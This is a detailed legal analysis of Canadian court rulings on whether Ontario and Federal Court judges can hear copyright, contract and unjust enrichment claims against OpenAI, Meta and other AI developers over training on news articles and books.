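The publishers could cite these rulings to show that judges no longer treat scraping as something that happens only where the company keeps its computers. But the rulings concern how far a province's privacy statute can reach, and the British Columbia judges pointed out that the test for this differs from the one in Van Breda. Blakes notes that the judges also gave weight to the special status of privacy in Canadian law, which a newspaper's commercial interest in its articles does not have. The rulings also don't settle the territorial reach of the Copyright Act, because it is a federal statute with its own case law.

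### An injunction that stopped at the border

Equustek won in three Canadian courts but could not enforce its injunction against Google in the United States. Three weeks after losing in the Supreme Court of Canada, Google sued Equustek in a federal court in California, according to IR Global's *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet*. Google asked the court to declare the Canadian injunction unenforceable in the United States and to block any attempt to enforce it there. Equustek did not defend the case. In November 2017 the judge granted Google a preliminary injunction, relying on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The court made that injunction permanent the following month.

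The Canadian order remained in force because a judge in British Columbia refused to cancel it in 2018, reasoning that Google could obey it without breaking American law. Google still had a large business in Canada and good reason to comply with Canadian court orders.

Section 230 would be a less natural defence for Anthropic, because the publishers are complaining about Anthropic's own copying. An American judge might still hesitate to enforce a Canadian order about how engineers in California train a model.

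Damages would probably be easier to collect. A California statute provides for the recognition of foreign money judgments, but not injunctions. A judge there must refuse recognition if the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction over the defendant. The statute lists several circumstances that rule out that objection, including that the defendant had a business office in the foreign country and the claim arose from business done through it. The list is not exhaustive, so the publishers could argue that online business should also be enough, but they might have to litigate Anthropic's presence in Ontario a second time.

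## Toronto Star v. OpenAI in the Superior Court, November 2025

On 7 November 2025, Justice Jessica Kimmel of the Superior Court ruled that Canadian news publishers could sue six OpenAI companies in Ontario. She followed Equustek and treated OpenAI's online activity as business in the province. She also found a good arguable case that OpenAI had infringed copyright in Ontario and entered into contracts there. A plaintiff needs only one presumptive connecting factor, so either of these findings could support jurisdiction without Equustek.

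The decision is *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc.*, 2025 ONSC 6217. Sookman (2026), in *ALAI Copyright*, reproduces the decision's main passages on copyright with paragraph numbers.

### What OpenAI asked for, and the evidence it filed

In late November 2024, the six businesses that later sued Anthropic, together with CBC/Radio-Canada, filed a claim against ten OpenAI companies. The companies jointly asked the judge to set aside service of the claim (the formal delivery that brings a defendant into a lawsuit) and to stay or dismiss the case. If she found that she had jurisdiction, they wanted her to leave the dispute to an American court.

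Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* reports that OpenAI said it wasn't located in Ontario, did no business there, and had crawled the web and trained its models elsewhere. According to Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI also argued that Canadian copyright law could not apply to acts outside Canada, such as training on American servers, and that an American court was a better place to settle new legal questions about AI development.

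OpenAI filed a good deal of evidence about where it carries out its activities. An earlier ruling in the same case, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), describes some of that evidence. Robert Wu gave evidence about the corporate structure, including which of the ten companies operated a business. Colin Reid and Mark Baker addressed how OpenAI's systems crawl and fetch web pages, and Shantanu Jain addressed how the company trains and runs its models.

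In that earlier ruling, from August 2025, Justice Kimmel let OpenAI keep parts of the evidence out of the public file because competitors could have exploited them. Journalists from the Toronto Star and the CBC, whose employers were suing OpenAI, sent their own lawyer to argue against the order. The sealed parts include the locations of some computing clusters and information about which companies hold the models. Outsiders, including Anthropic's lawyers, can therefore read the judge's conclusions about OpenAI's links to Ontario but cannot check all the evidence for them. Anthropic's lawyers may therefore find it hard to tell exactly how their client's operations differ from OpenAI's.

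Justice Kimmel also had to decide whether OpenAI had attorned by asking her to rule on subject-matter jurisdiction. Wolanski and Taillieu, in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, quote her answer that attornment "is not entrapment". Attornment requires a deliberate, voluntary act that shows a willingness to accept the court's authority, and OpenAI had made its objection clear from the outset.

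### Authority over copyright claims

OpenAI argued that the Superior Court lacked subject-matter jurisdiction because the Copyright Act does not apply outside Canada and the alleged copying took place abroad. On this view, the publishers had no Canadian copyright claim for the court to hear.

Justice Kimmel thought this stretched subject-matter jurisdiction too far. In paragraph 28 she asked only whether a statute or an arbitration agreement had taken away the Superior Court's authority over the publishers' claims. The location of the copying does not affect the answer. She compared the Copyright Act with Ontario's labour relations statute, which sends certain workplace disputes to arbitrators. The Copyright Act has no similar rule keeping copyright owners out of the Superior Court.

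OpenAI cited *Thumbnail Creative Group Inc. v. Blu*, a 2009 British Columbia ruling, to argue that an act abroad cannot infringe Canadian copyright. Justice Kimmel pointed out in paragraph 35 that the judge in that case was deciding whether the dispute had enough connection with British Columbia. She therefore moved OpenAI's argument about geography to the part of her decision on personal jurisdiction, where such connections matter.

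The judge did not have to decide the territorial reach of the Copyright Act. OpenAI could have asked her to do so under rule 21 of Ontario's civil procedure rules, which lets a judge strike out a claim that has no basis in law. It had not, "presumably intentionally, to avoid attorning", she wrote in paragraph 38. To attorn is to accept a court's authority, and a defendant that asks for a ruling on the merits may be doing so. OpenAI preserved its objection to the Ontario court's jurisdiction, but had to postpone its argument about the Act's reach, which may be its best defence to the copyright claim.

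The contract and unjust enrichment claims raised the question of pre-emption, meaning whether the Copyright Act leaves room for other claims over the same conduct. Section 89 says that nobody has copyright except under that Act or another Act of Parliament. OpenAI argued that the Act is a complete code, so the publishers could not use contract or unjust enrichment to get a remedy the Act does not provide. For example, if the Act allowed a researcher to copy a chapter of a book without paying, letting the publisher recover the price of the chapter as unjust enrichment would largely defeat that permission.

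Justice Kimmel held in paragraphs 41 and 42 that this argument concerned the merits and that OpenAI should have raised it under rule 21. She did not say it was wrong, so OpenAI can still argue that the Act defeats the claims. Smart & Biggar reports that she found nothing in the Act that pre-empted the claims, which is true only in the sense that nothing in the Act stopped her from hearing them.

Arbitration caused less difficulty because nobody relied on an arbitration agreement, according to Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025). The law firm represents the publishers, so its account favours them, but other firms' summaries agree on the main findings.

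### Doing business in Ontario online

To decide personal jurisdiction, Justice Kimmel applied the Van Breda test and asked whether the publishers had a good arguable case for at least one presumptive connecting factor. She first considered whether OpenAI carried on business in Ontario.

She relied on several facts, compiled here from Lenczner Slaght and from Wolanski and Taillieu. OpenAI crawled websites in Canada and used the data to develop its models. It advertised to people in Ontario, made contracts with customers there and used their prompts to improve its models. It also held Canadian trademark registrations.

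As Sookman observes, these activities are all virtual. Justice Kimmel followed the British Columbia judges' reasoning in Equustek, which treated Google's crawler, search engine and advertising sales as parts of one business. OpenAI's activities are connected in a similar way. It uses articles from Canadian sites to build its models, charges people in Ontario to use them, and uses what those people type to help develop later versions.

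Some of these facts would prove little by themselves. A company can register a trademark in Canada without doing business in Ontario, and the Supreme Court of Canada said in 2012 that advertising in a province is not enough. Crawling "Canadian" sites doesn't necessarily point to Ontario either, since a site could be in Halifax. The customers are the strongest evidence, because a company that signs up people in Ontario, takes their money and learns from their prompts has a continuing relationship with the province, wherever it keeps its computers.

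### Whether OpenAI infringed copyright in Ontario

The next connecting factor is a tort committed in the province. In *Pourshian v. Walt Disney* (2021), Ontario's Divisional Court called copyright infringement "essentially a statutory tort" and applied this factor to it. Justice Kimmel therefore asked whether the publishers had a good arguable case that OpenAI infringed their copyright in Ontario.

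Part of the disagreement was about which computers mattered. OpenAI accepted that servers in Ontario and Quebec had hosted some of the publishers' works, at least in the earlier part of a period that began in 2015. It said this was irrelevant because data gathering takes place where a machine receives the crawler's request and sends back the page. That machine may be far from the publisher's server. For example, a Toronto newspaper can keep its website on a server in the city and pay a company such as Cloudflare to store copies around the world. A crawler in Iowa might then get an article from a machine in Chicago without contacting the Toronto server.

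OpenAI's evidence did not rule out a connection to Ontario, however. One of its experts, Phil Isaak, thought it unlikely that the data had passed through Ontario or ended up there in most of the several routes the publishers said it might have taken, but in one it clearly had. OpenAI said it trained its models on clusters outside the province, and its witnesses testified that it used the material for other purposes "mostly" outside Ontario.

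The judge noted in paragraph 82 that none of this amounted to saying that nothing had happened in Ontario. That was a serious problem for OpenAI because the standard of proof was so low. A judge can hardly conclude at an early stage that a claim has no chance of success when the defendant's evidence leaves open that some of the alleged conduct took place in the province.

She then considered which activities could count. She relied on SOCAN, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about music on the internet, and accepted that a transmission can have a sufficient connection with Canada if it starts or ends there. In paragraph 83 she applied that principle both to articles that leave Canada through scraping and to copied material that comes back in an answer or inside the model itself. She limited this to activities "to the extent that" they infringe copyright, and did not find that any of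 them does.

OpenAI also argued that the publishers objected only to copying for training, which happened entirely outside Canada. On its reading, they had not alleged that the models were themselves infringing copies or that ChatGPT's answers to people in Ontario infringed copyright.

Justice Kimmel found this reading too narrow. The publishers alleged that OpenAI scraped their websites and collected their articles from other sources, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages partly stored in Canada. They alleged that it used the articles both to train its models and to run them, including through an additional data set that the models can draw on when answering a prompt. They also objected to OpenAI's sale of the resulting products in Canada, some of them through Microsoft.

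The most useful allegation for the publishers may be one she quoted in paragraph 87, that OpenAI's models are stored on servers at a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. If a model stored there contains copies of their articles, then there are copies in Ontario, even on the view that only the place of storage matters. But the allegation is unproven, and it is disputed whether a model counts as a copy of the text used to train it.

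In paragraph 83, the judge treats articles sent from or through Canada as a link to Ontario. The national border is the one that matters for the Copyright Act, which is federal, but a server in Montreal should count for much less than one in Toronto when deciding whether an Ontario court has authority. This distinction probably made no difference to OpenAI, given the Toronto data centre and the company's customers in the province, but it could matter to a developer whose only Canadian servers are in Quebec.

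Wolanski and Taillieu report that the judge also found a good arguable case for breach of contract and unjust enrichment in Ontario. On enrichment, she found that some of the OpenAI companies had profited from wrongful acts by subsidiaries that did business in the province, according to Lenczner Slaght. That presumably mattered for parent companies that ran no crawler and sold no subscriptions themselves. All of these findings were necessarily provisional at this stage.

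### Website terms as contracts

The publishers relied on their websites' terms of use for the remaining factor, a contract made in Ontario and connected with the dispute. Justice Kimmel found a good arguable case that OpenAI became bound by those terms when it accessed the sites, and that it broke them by scraping articles and using them commercially. She also accepted that these were Ontario contracts.

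Lawyers call terms of this kind a "browsewrap" agreement. The website's owner posts the terms, often behind a link at the bottom of the page, and declares that anyone who uses the site accepts them, even without ticking a box. This is an odd way to make a contract, because many visitors never see the terms.

The judge relied on *Century 21 Canada Limited Partnership v. Rogers Communications Inc.* (2011), in which a British Columbia court enforced a real estate company's browsewrap terms against businesses that had scraped its website. Sookman quotes the two reasons the judge took from that case: the terms had been available to the scrapers, and the scrapers had similar terms on their own website. The second reason doesn't prove acceptance, but a company that tells its own visitors they accept its terms by browsing can't easily claim to be surprised when another site does the same.

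In Century 21, the British Columbia court held that website terms bind a user only if the site brought them to the user's attention and gave the user a chance to read them, and the user accepted them in some way. The court also took into account whether the user was a consumer or a business, and whether the user came once or often. These last two factors help the publishers, because a company that sends a crawler to a newspaper's website every day, for profit, can fairly be expected to check the site's terms, even if someone who opens a single recipe has little reason to look for them.

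By contrast, in *1395804 Ontario Ltd. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2016), the Federal Court refused to hold readers to the terms of Blacklock's, a news service with a paywall. Blacklock's had not made sure that its subscribers knew about the terms, although it could simply have asked them to confirm that they had read and accepted those terms. The court required proof that a user knew about the terms, and would not infer this from users' supposed sophistication.

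It is unclear how these cases apply to a crawler. A crawler cannot understand a contract, so it makes sense to consider what the people who built and ran it knew. They might have read the terms of major news sites before deploying it, or kept running it after a publisher complained. The design of the publishers' sites also matters, including how prominent the terms were. Sookman criticises Justice Kimmel for not examining such evidence, or asking whether the sites had used robots.txt to tell crawlers not to access them. She needed to find only a good arguable case, but the publishers will have to prove much more at trial.

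### Why OpenAI could not rebut the links

OpenAI could still have avoided the court's jurisdiction by showing that these links did not reflect a real relationship between the dispute and Ontario. Justice Kimmel had said she would consider at this stage how much of the activity took place abroad. She concluded that, taken together, OpenAI's connections with Ontario were not weak.

Taking the links together does not conflict with Van Breda's rule against adding up weak links. That rule prevents a judge from using a collection of unlisted links in place of a recognised one. Justice Kimmel had already found three recognised links and was now asking how much they showed about the dispute.

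According to Sookman, her answer drew heavily on SOCAN. Under that decision, courts consider the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user, and the weight of each varies from case to case. A developer that trains its models entirely in the United States can therefore still have substantial links with Ontario, because publishers there supply some of the content and people there use the product. A test based only on where the developer made its copies would have been much better for OpenAI.

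The facts were also less favourable to OpenAI than those in the Sinclair case had been to the Italian companies. OpenAI had chosen to offer its services in Ontario, and the publishers were suing over the material it had allegedly used to build those services.

### Why the case did not move to the United States

OpenAI argued in the alternative that the court should decline to hear the case under the doctrine of forum non conveniens. To succeed, it had to show that the United States was clearly the more appropriate place for the case. The judge found that the relevant factors favoured Ontario, individually and collectively.

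The first was the governing law. According to Carters, she noted that the claims depend mainly on Canadian and Ontario law. An American judge can apply foreign law, but this case may depend on how far Canada's Copyright Act reaches, which Canadian courts have not settled for AI training. OpenAI's argument that the Act does not cover what it did is therefore a reason to keep the case in Canada, even if OpenAI is right.

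Barrie 360 reports that OpenAI also argued that American courts might find it lawful to train AI models on copyrighted works, and that it would be "problematic" for an Ontario court to reach the opposite conclusion under Canadian law. Justice Kimmel did not think a Canadian claim should be blocked because similar claims might arise in a country with different laws. Copyright owners were already suing AI developers in the United States, but she found no parallel proceedings there. Two courts that apply different statutes to the same conduct can reach different results without either being wrong. A company that sells the same product in both countries faces such differences in other areas of law, such as privacy and consumer protection.

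Carters reports that, in weighing convenience, the judge considered where the publishers were and where they said they had lost money. Losses at home can't establish jurisdiction, but a judge can consider them at this later stage. Distance mattered little because modern litigation tools make it easier to run a case across a border. OpenAI's engineers could presumably testify by video from California. Cottier and McCann, in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*, also mention the sophistication of the parties, which probably helped neither side much, since both are large businesses with experienced lawyers.

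OpenAI had the burden of proving that an Ontario judgment would be unenforceable and did not meet it, so this factor did not help OpenAI. The finding does not guarantee that the publishers could enforce everything they want, as Google's response to the Equustek injunction showed.

Finally, the judge thought the fair and efficient working of the legal system favoured letting "Canadian authors of Canadian-created Works" sue foreign companies in Canada for breaches of Canadian law, provided the court has jurisdiction over those companies. This reasoning would favour Ontario in almost any case that a Canadian publisher brought there against a foreign AI developer, so it helps less than the other factors in deciding which cases belong elsewhere.

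### Six companies stayed in the case and four left

The publishers had sued the main OpenAI companies and several related investment vehicles. The judge considered the ten companies separately, and the results differed. Lenczner Slaght says there may be an exception to the rule that companies are considered separately where the plaintiff alleges that one company acted as another's agent, or alleges improper purpose, fraud or a conspiracy under a single controlling mind.

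| OpenAI companies | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc.; OpenAI OpCo, LLC; OpenAI, LLC; OpenAI Global, LLC; OAI Corporation; OpenAI Holdings, LLC | The claim continues in Ontario | They are the main operating and parent companies, and the judge found that they had sufficient links to Ontario, directly or through subsidiaries |
| OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC; OpenAI GP, LLC; OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, LLC; OpenAI Startup Fund I, LP | The claim does not continue in Ontario | The publishers had not shown that these companies, which include startup and investment entities, took part in the alleged conduct |

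Lawyers Cottier and McCann say the judge stayed the action against the four companies in the second group, while Sookman, also a lawyer, says the judge dismissed it. A stay halts a case and a dismissal ends it, but either way the four companies no longer had to defend themselves in Ontario. The judge did not decide whether they had done anything wrong.

Losing those defendants probably did little harm to the publishers' case. The remaining defendants include OpenAI's main operating business and its parents, the companies most likely to have run the crawlers, trained the models or received the profits. But the split shows why each company's role in a corporate group matters. A parent that never contacts a customer may stay in the case because it profited from what its subsidiaries did in Ontario, while an investment fund that shares its name may be let out.

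### What the judge left open

Justice Kimmel did not decide whether the Copyright Act applies to training outside Canada. According to Sookman, her decision made clear that OpenAI could raise the Act's territorial limits later in the case. If OpenAI wins on that point, the publishers could lose much of their infringement claim. OpenAI can also still argue that the Act pre-empts the contract and enrichment claims.

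She had good reason to leave these issues undecided. As she noted in paragraph 42, a rule 21 motion tests whether a claim is legally viable, and its outcome can prevent the parties from arguing the same point again. OpenAI had not asked for such a ruling, and the publishers had not had to prepare for one.

The judge also did not decide whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright, whether a model is a copy of its training data, or whether OpenAI had agreed to the publishers' terms. OpenAI appealed before any of those questions reached trial.

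## Toronto Star v. OpenAI in the Court of Appeal, November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI, Inc.*, 2026 ONCA 814. The publishers can therefore continue their case in Ontario against the six OpenAI companies that Justice Kimmel had kept in it. According to Sookman's comment of 24 November, Justice B.W. Miller wrote the reasons.

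The Canadian Press, itself a plaintiff, reported that day that the publishers had launched the suit "a year ago" (*Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The suit was almost two years old by then. *The OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit* (Osman, 2025) dates the statement of claim to 28 November 2024. The agency had used the same words correctly a year earlier, in its report on Justice Kimmel's ruling (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The error matters a little because it understates how long the parties argued about where to hold the case, which was most of two years.

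### How much the result shows

The Canadian Press reported that the court dismissed OpenAI's appeal, but didn't give the court's reasons. Justice Kimmel had found three links between OpenAI and Ontario: business in the province, infringement there, and contracts made there. The publishers needed only one, so the dismissal shows that the court accepted at least one link, but not how many. For example, if the appeal judges thought that copies in a Toronto data centre were enough, they could have dismissed the appeal without deciding whether a crawler can accept a contract.

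Appeal courts review a judge's order and can uphold it for reasons the judge never gave, so dismissing the appeal did not necessarily mean approving everything in the 2025 ruling. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies*, by the publishers' law firm, describes that ruling as a precedent that foreign technology companies offering services in Canada can face litigation there "even for internet-based conduct". The dismissal is consistent with that broad reading, but also with a much narrower one, in which the Ontario court has jurisdiction over OpenAI because of something particular to OpenAI.

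The dismissal also leaves OpenAI free to argue later that the Copyright Act does not apply to training abroad, or that the Act pre-empts the contract and unjust enrichment claims.

Canadian appeal judges normally decide questions of law afresh. They overturn a finding of fact only if the first judge made a clear and serious error that affected the result. They usually show the same deference on mixed questions, where a judge applies a legal rule to particular facts, unless the judge got the rule itself wrong. Sookman's criticisms of the 2025 ruling would therefore face different standards, since some are about the law and others are closer to complaints about evidence. These are his arguments and not necessarily OpenAI's grounds of appeal.

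### Chevron, H.M.B. Holdings and the need for an office

Justice Kimmel relied on Equustek to find that OpenAI did business in Ontario, although every activity she listed was virtual. Barry Sookman objects that she did not mention Chevron or H.M.B. Holdings, which he reads as requiring a physical presence. His objection is mainly about the law. If he is right, she was wrong to find that OpenAI did business in Ontario, no matter how many subscribers it had in Toronto.

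The best reply is that both cases were about a company's general presence in a province, and a presumptive connecting factor may require less. Conflict of Laws explains that in H.M.B. the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the idea that the standard for presence changes when a court is enforcing a foreign judgment instead of hearing a new claim. That gives Sookman some support, because the Court preferred one meaning over several, but that uniform meaning covers only presence.

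Norton Rose Fulbright's *Carry on business* explains that whether a defendant carries on business in a province is a question of fact. Appeal courts generally defer to lower courts on such questions. That deference helped the defendant in H.M.B., where the Supreme Court of Canada saw no error in the lower courts' conclusion that Antigua did no business in British Columbia. Antigua's representatives there introduced investors and completed preliminary forms but had no power to make decisions. In the OpenAI case, deference would favour the publishers. Once an appeal court accepted that online business can count, it would have little reason to reweigh the crawling, customers and advertising.

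It is fair to criticize Justice Kimmel's reasons for omitting the two cases, but the omission does not prove that she reached the wrong result. The dismissal doesn't resolve the argument either, because the publishers could have won on infringement alone.

The Court of Appeal's earlier decision about Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a more awkward precedent for the publishers. The court held that using a global internet platform from Ontario was not enough to give the province's courts jurisdiction, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. It also stayed the remaining claim, against Coinbase Canada, because Ontario was not the convenient place to hear it. An exchange has customers, as ChatGPT does, so the publishers can't rely only on the fact that people in Ontario use OpenAI's product.

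The publishers can point to what OpenAI allegedly took, whereas the Coinbase plaintiff's dispute was about a platform and its users. They say OpenAI collected articles from their sites, built a product from them and sold it in Ontario. On that account, the dispute involves both OpenAI's Ontario customers and the Ontario businesses whose articles it used.

The Coinbase ruling is also less help to OpenAI on its request to move the case to the United States. The Court of Appeal gave great weight in Coinbase to comity, the respect that one country's courts owe to another's, but that was securities litigation. The court said comity outweighed a plaintiff's "perceived loss of juridical advantage", meaning a legal benefit available only at home. A forum selection clause also favoured Ireland, and the court saw no evidence that a case there would be unconscionable.

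The publishers are not suing as ChatGPT customers, so a similar clause in OpenAI's user terms would not obviously apply to their claim. Comity also matters less in a copyright case, because an American court that took over the case would still have to interpret Canada's statute, and an Ontario judgment under that statute would not stop American judges from applying their own law to the same training run.

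### A test for communication, applied to copying

Sookman's most serious objection is to the finding that OpenAI arguably infringed copyright in Ontario. A copyright owner has separate rights to reproduce a work and to communicate it to the public, for example by streaming a song. Justice Kimmel took her test from SOCAN, the 2004 decision about communicating music over the internet, but the publishers' main complaint is about reproduction.

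The answer can depend on which right is at issue. Suppose a company in Dallas downloads a photograph from a server in Toronto and saves it to a disk there in Dallas. The transmission started in Toronto, which counts towards a real and substantial connection with Canada, but the copy was made in Dallas.

Sookman cites the Federal Court of Appeal's 2010 ruling in Sirius and the Federal Court's 2024 ruling in Maier Estate for the stricter approach. He reads them to mean that the SOCAN test does not apply to reproduction, and that only the place where someone fixes the copy in a material form matters. On that reading, copying onto a server outside Canada would not infringe Canadian copyright, even if the original came from a newsroom in Hamilton.

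The objection also affects the rebuttal stage, because Justice Kimmel used SOCAN again when she decided that OpenAI's links to Ontario reflected a real relationship with the dispute. If she chose the wrong test for copying, the same mistake made those links look stronger than they were.

OpenAI had also relied on SOCAN, but to keep foreign copying out of the Act, whereas the judge used it to connect that copying with Canada. OpenAI argued that the decision's real and substantial connection test limited the Superior Court's subject-matter jurisdiction, an argument that Sookman says the judge did not address. OpenAI could still say, consistently enough, that SOCAN sets an outer limit on the Act and that a narrower rule applies to copying.

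Federal court decisions do not bind Ontario judges, so Justice Kimmel was free to disagree with Sirius and Maier Estate. Her decision would have been stronger if she had explained why she did. The distinction between the right to communicate a work and the right to reproduce it is sensible, since a communication has both a sender and a recipient, while a copy exists in a particular place. A rule based on the source's location would also be strange, because a student in Brazil who saved an article from a Toronto website could infringe Canadian copyright without ever having dealt with Canada.

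Even if Sookman is right about the law, the facts could still support the infringement link. The publishers say OpenAI stores its models at a Toronto data centre. A copy fixed on a machine there would satisfy the strict test, and the publishers needed only a good arguable case that such a copy existed. Data that merely passed through Ontario might not be enough, because a router can forward a page without keeping it.

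The objection is weaker still for ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT sends a publisher's text to someone in Ottawa, the publisher could argue that OpenAI communicated the work as well as copying it, and SOCAN would then be the natural authority. OpenAI might respond that an answer to one person is not a communication "to the public". That dispute would be about what the Act prohibits, and it would be odd to settle it before the publishers had shown what ChatGPT's answers contain.

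Sookman is therefore probably right that SOCAN was a poor guide to where training copies are made, and his point should matter more later in the case than it did at the jurisdiction stage. If OpenAI trained its models entirely in the United States, the strict rule could defeat much of the infringement claim without showing that the Ontario court was wrong to hear it.

### Terms that nobody may have read

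The contract link looks the most vulnerable of the three. Sookman argues that Justice Kimmel skipped the ordinary requirements for a contract, such as notice and acceptance, when she found that the publishers' website terms arguably bound OpenAI.

For acceptance, he cites a 2020 Supreme Court of Canada decision, *Owners, Strata Plan LMS 3905 v. Crystal Square Parking Corp.* Courts look for an outward sign of agreement, not a private intention to agree. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, even if they privately regret it, because everyone in the room would understand the gesture that way. It is much less clear whether a crawler's request for a page shows agreement, because the request looks the same whether or not the company's lawyers have read the site's terms.

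The evidence Sookman wanted about robots.txt and HTTP response headers (instructions a server sends along with a page) could hurt the publishers as well as help them. It might show that they had told crawler operators what they did not allow. But a company that ignores a publisher's instructions has not obviously agreed to a contract with that publisher. It may have done something else wrong, and the publishers have a separate claim about bypassing technical barriers.

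A better argument for acceptance would rest on OpenAI's conduct over time. If a publisher sent OpenAI its terms and OpenAI kept crawling the site, the publisher could argue that each further visit was a choice to use the site on those terms. OpenAI could answer that it had rejected the terms and believed it needed no permission to read a public page. The outcome would depend on letters, dates and the design of each website, which a judge can examine much better at trial.

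The stricter pleading rule from the Sinclair case makes this link harder to defend at the jurisdiction stage too. The rule exempts only plaintiffs whose contract is obvious and undisputed, and a contract between a newspaper and a crawler's owner is neither.

Losing this link would probably have made little difference to the publishers on appeal, because the contract claim could still go ahead based on either the infringement link or the business link. The publishers would still have to prove at trial that a contract existed.

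### Whether OpenAI can go to the Supreme Court of Canada

OpenAI needs leave to appeal further. The Supreme Court Act normally gives a party 60 days from the judgment to apply, which puts the deadline at about 12 January 2027. On the day of the ruling, BNN Bloomberg mentioned no plan to apply, but OpenAI had had little time to read the reasons.

The Supreme Court of Canada can extend the deadline for applying for leave. In a dispute between two companies, ID Inc. and StrategyCorp, the Court of Appeal ruled on 3 December 2024, and the Supreme Court extended the time for applying to 4 March 2025, about a month past the usual limit. It refused leave on 18 September 2025, more than nine months after the appeal ruling. In another Ontario case, it refused leave on 20 November 2025, about seven and a half months after the appeal judgment of 4 April. At a similar pace, OpenAI would get an answer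 between late June and the end of August 2027, though two cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

To get leave to appeal, OpenAI would have to show that the case raises a question of public importance, or a legal issue important enough that the Supreme Court of Canada ought to decide it. A mistake by the Court of Appeal would not be enough on its own. The Supreme Court refuses most applications, usually without giving reasons, and a refusal does not mean it agrees with the court below.

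OpenAI would have a respectable application. The Supreme Court of Canada left open in 2012 whether online trade can amount to carrying on business, and in 2021 it left open whether a connecting factor needs less than full presence. Answers would help the thousands of foreign companies that sell to Canadians over the internet without an office in the country, as well as people who might want to sue them.

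However, this may be the wrong case for answering that question. If the alleged copies in Toronto would give Ontario courts jurisdiction over OpenAI anyway, a ruling on virtual business would not change the result. The Supreme Court of Canada also revisited personal jurisdiction in July 2025, in the Sinclair case, and might prefer to see how lower courts apply that decision first. And Justice Kimmel did not decide the territorial reach of the Copyright Act, the issue of greatest interest to AI developers. The Supreme Court would have good reason to wait for a case with findings about where the copying took place.

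Applying for leave would not automatically stop the lawsuit, but OpenAI could ask the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court of Canada for a stay. It would have to show that its application raised a serious issue, that it would suffer irreparable harm if the case continued, and that the balance of convenience favoured a pause. It could argue that it should not have to hand over confidential training records to a court that might lack jurisdiction over it. The publishers could answer that a judge can seal those records, as Justice Kimmel already has with some of OpenAI's evidence, and that they have waited since 2024 for a court to consider the merits of their claim.

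## Clare v. Meta: a claim struck because the training took place in the United States

On 24 November 2026, Justice Gagné of the Federal Court struck the statement of claim in *Clare v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, 2026 FC 1457. A group of authors had proposed a class action over Llama, Meta's family of language models. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), they lost because the copying and training happened in the United States. The judges in the OpenAI case had left open whether that is a defence under the Copyright Act.

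The same defence could defeat the publishers' claim about training, unless Anthropic made copies in Canada.

### What the authors lost

Canadian Lawyer's *Kerry Clare et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* names three plaintiffs, Kerry Clare, Stephen Burrows and Arianne Des Rochers, and dates the court file to 14 April 2025. Entangled Text refers to four authors, so another may have joined later. The plaintiffs also wanted to sue on behalf of other writers, which requires a judge's approval.

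Rule 221 of the Federal Courts Rules, like Ontario's rule 21, lets a judge strike a claim that "discloses no reasonable cause of action". The judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether it is plain and obvious that the claim would fail anyway. For example, if a man sues his neighbour for painting a fence an ugly colour, the judge can strike the claim without seeing the fence, because an ugly fence is not a legal wrong.

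Defendants also use this rule to dispute the court's authority over them. In a case against Queen Productions and Sony Music, the defendants relied on rule 221 to argue that the court lacked personal jurisdiction, according to an order of the Federal Court (2026). So the word "struck" does not by itself show which kind of objection succeeded before Justice Gagné. The reason Entangled Text gives better fits the objection that the plaintiffs have no claim under a Canadian statute. Where Meta trained Llama bears on that question much more than on whether a Canadian court has authority over a company with millions of Canadian users.

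The kind of objection also determines whether the judge can consider evidence. If a defendant argues that a claim discloses no cause of action, the judge considers only the plaintiff's allegations, so an author who alleges only that Meta copied books in California could lose because of that allegation. A defendant that disputes jurisdiction can file evidence about its data centres, as OpenAI did.

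A ruling that the copying took place outside Canada would also hurt a plaintiff more in the Federal Court than in Ontario, because the Federal Court can hear a dispute only if a federal law applies to it. If the Copyright Act does not cover copying in California, the Federal Court may have no claim left to decide, but the publishers could still pursue contract and unjust enrichment claims in the Superior Court.

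Justice Gagné could reach her result without disagreeing with the Ontario courts, since they had left the question open, and their rulings do not bind her. But her result is hard to reconcile with Justice Kimmel's view that scraping articles from Canadian servers could infringe copyright in Ontario, at least where the scraper saved them on American machines.

The case now depends largely on whether the court lets the authors amend their claim. Judges usually allow an amendment if it could fix the problem. The authors would have to describe something that Meta did in Canada, such as storing Llama on a server here or showing passages from their books to Canadian users. They could not fix a claim that was only about training in the United States.

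An appeal would go to the Federal Court of Appeal. The Federal Courts Act gives a party 30 days to appeal a final judgment, so the deadline here would be 24 December 2026. The limit is ten days for an order that does not end the case, such as one that strikes a claim but lets the plaintiff file a new version. There was no news of an appeal by 5 December.

### Where a communication takes place

Parliament can pass laws that apply outside Canada, but judges presume that a law applies only within Canada unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Copyright cases with a foreign element therefore often depend on where the act in question took place. Canadian courts have determined the location differently for sending a work to someone than for copying it.

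The leading case on sending is *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers* (2004). SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted internet service providers to pay for the music that passed through their networks. The Copyright Board, the tribunal that sets such royalties, decided that a communication takes place in Canada only if it comes from a server in the country. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that rule. Justice Binnie held that the Copyright Act can apply when Canada is either the sending or the receiving country, if the communication has a real and substantial connection with Canada. The Act can therefore cover a song streamed from Buffalo to Hamilton or from Hamilton to Buffalo.

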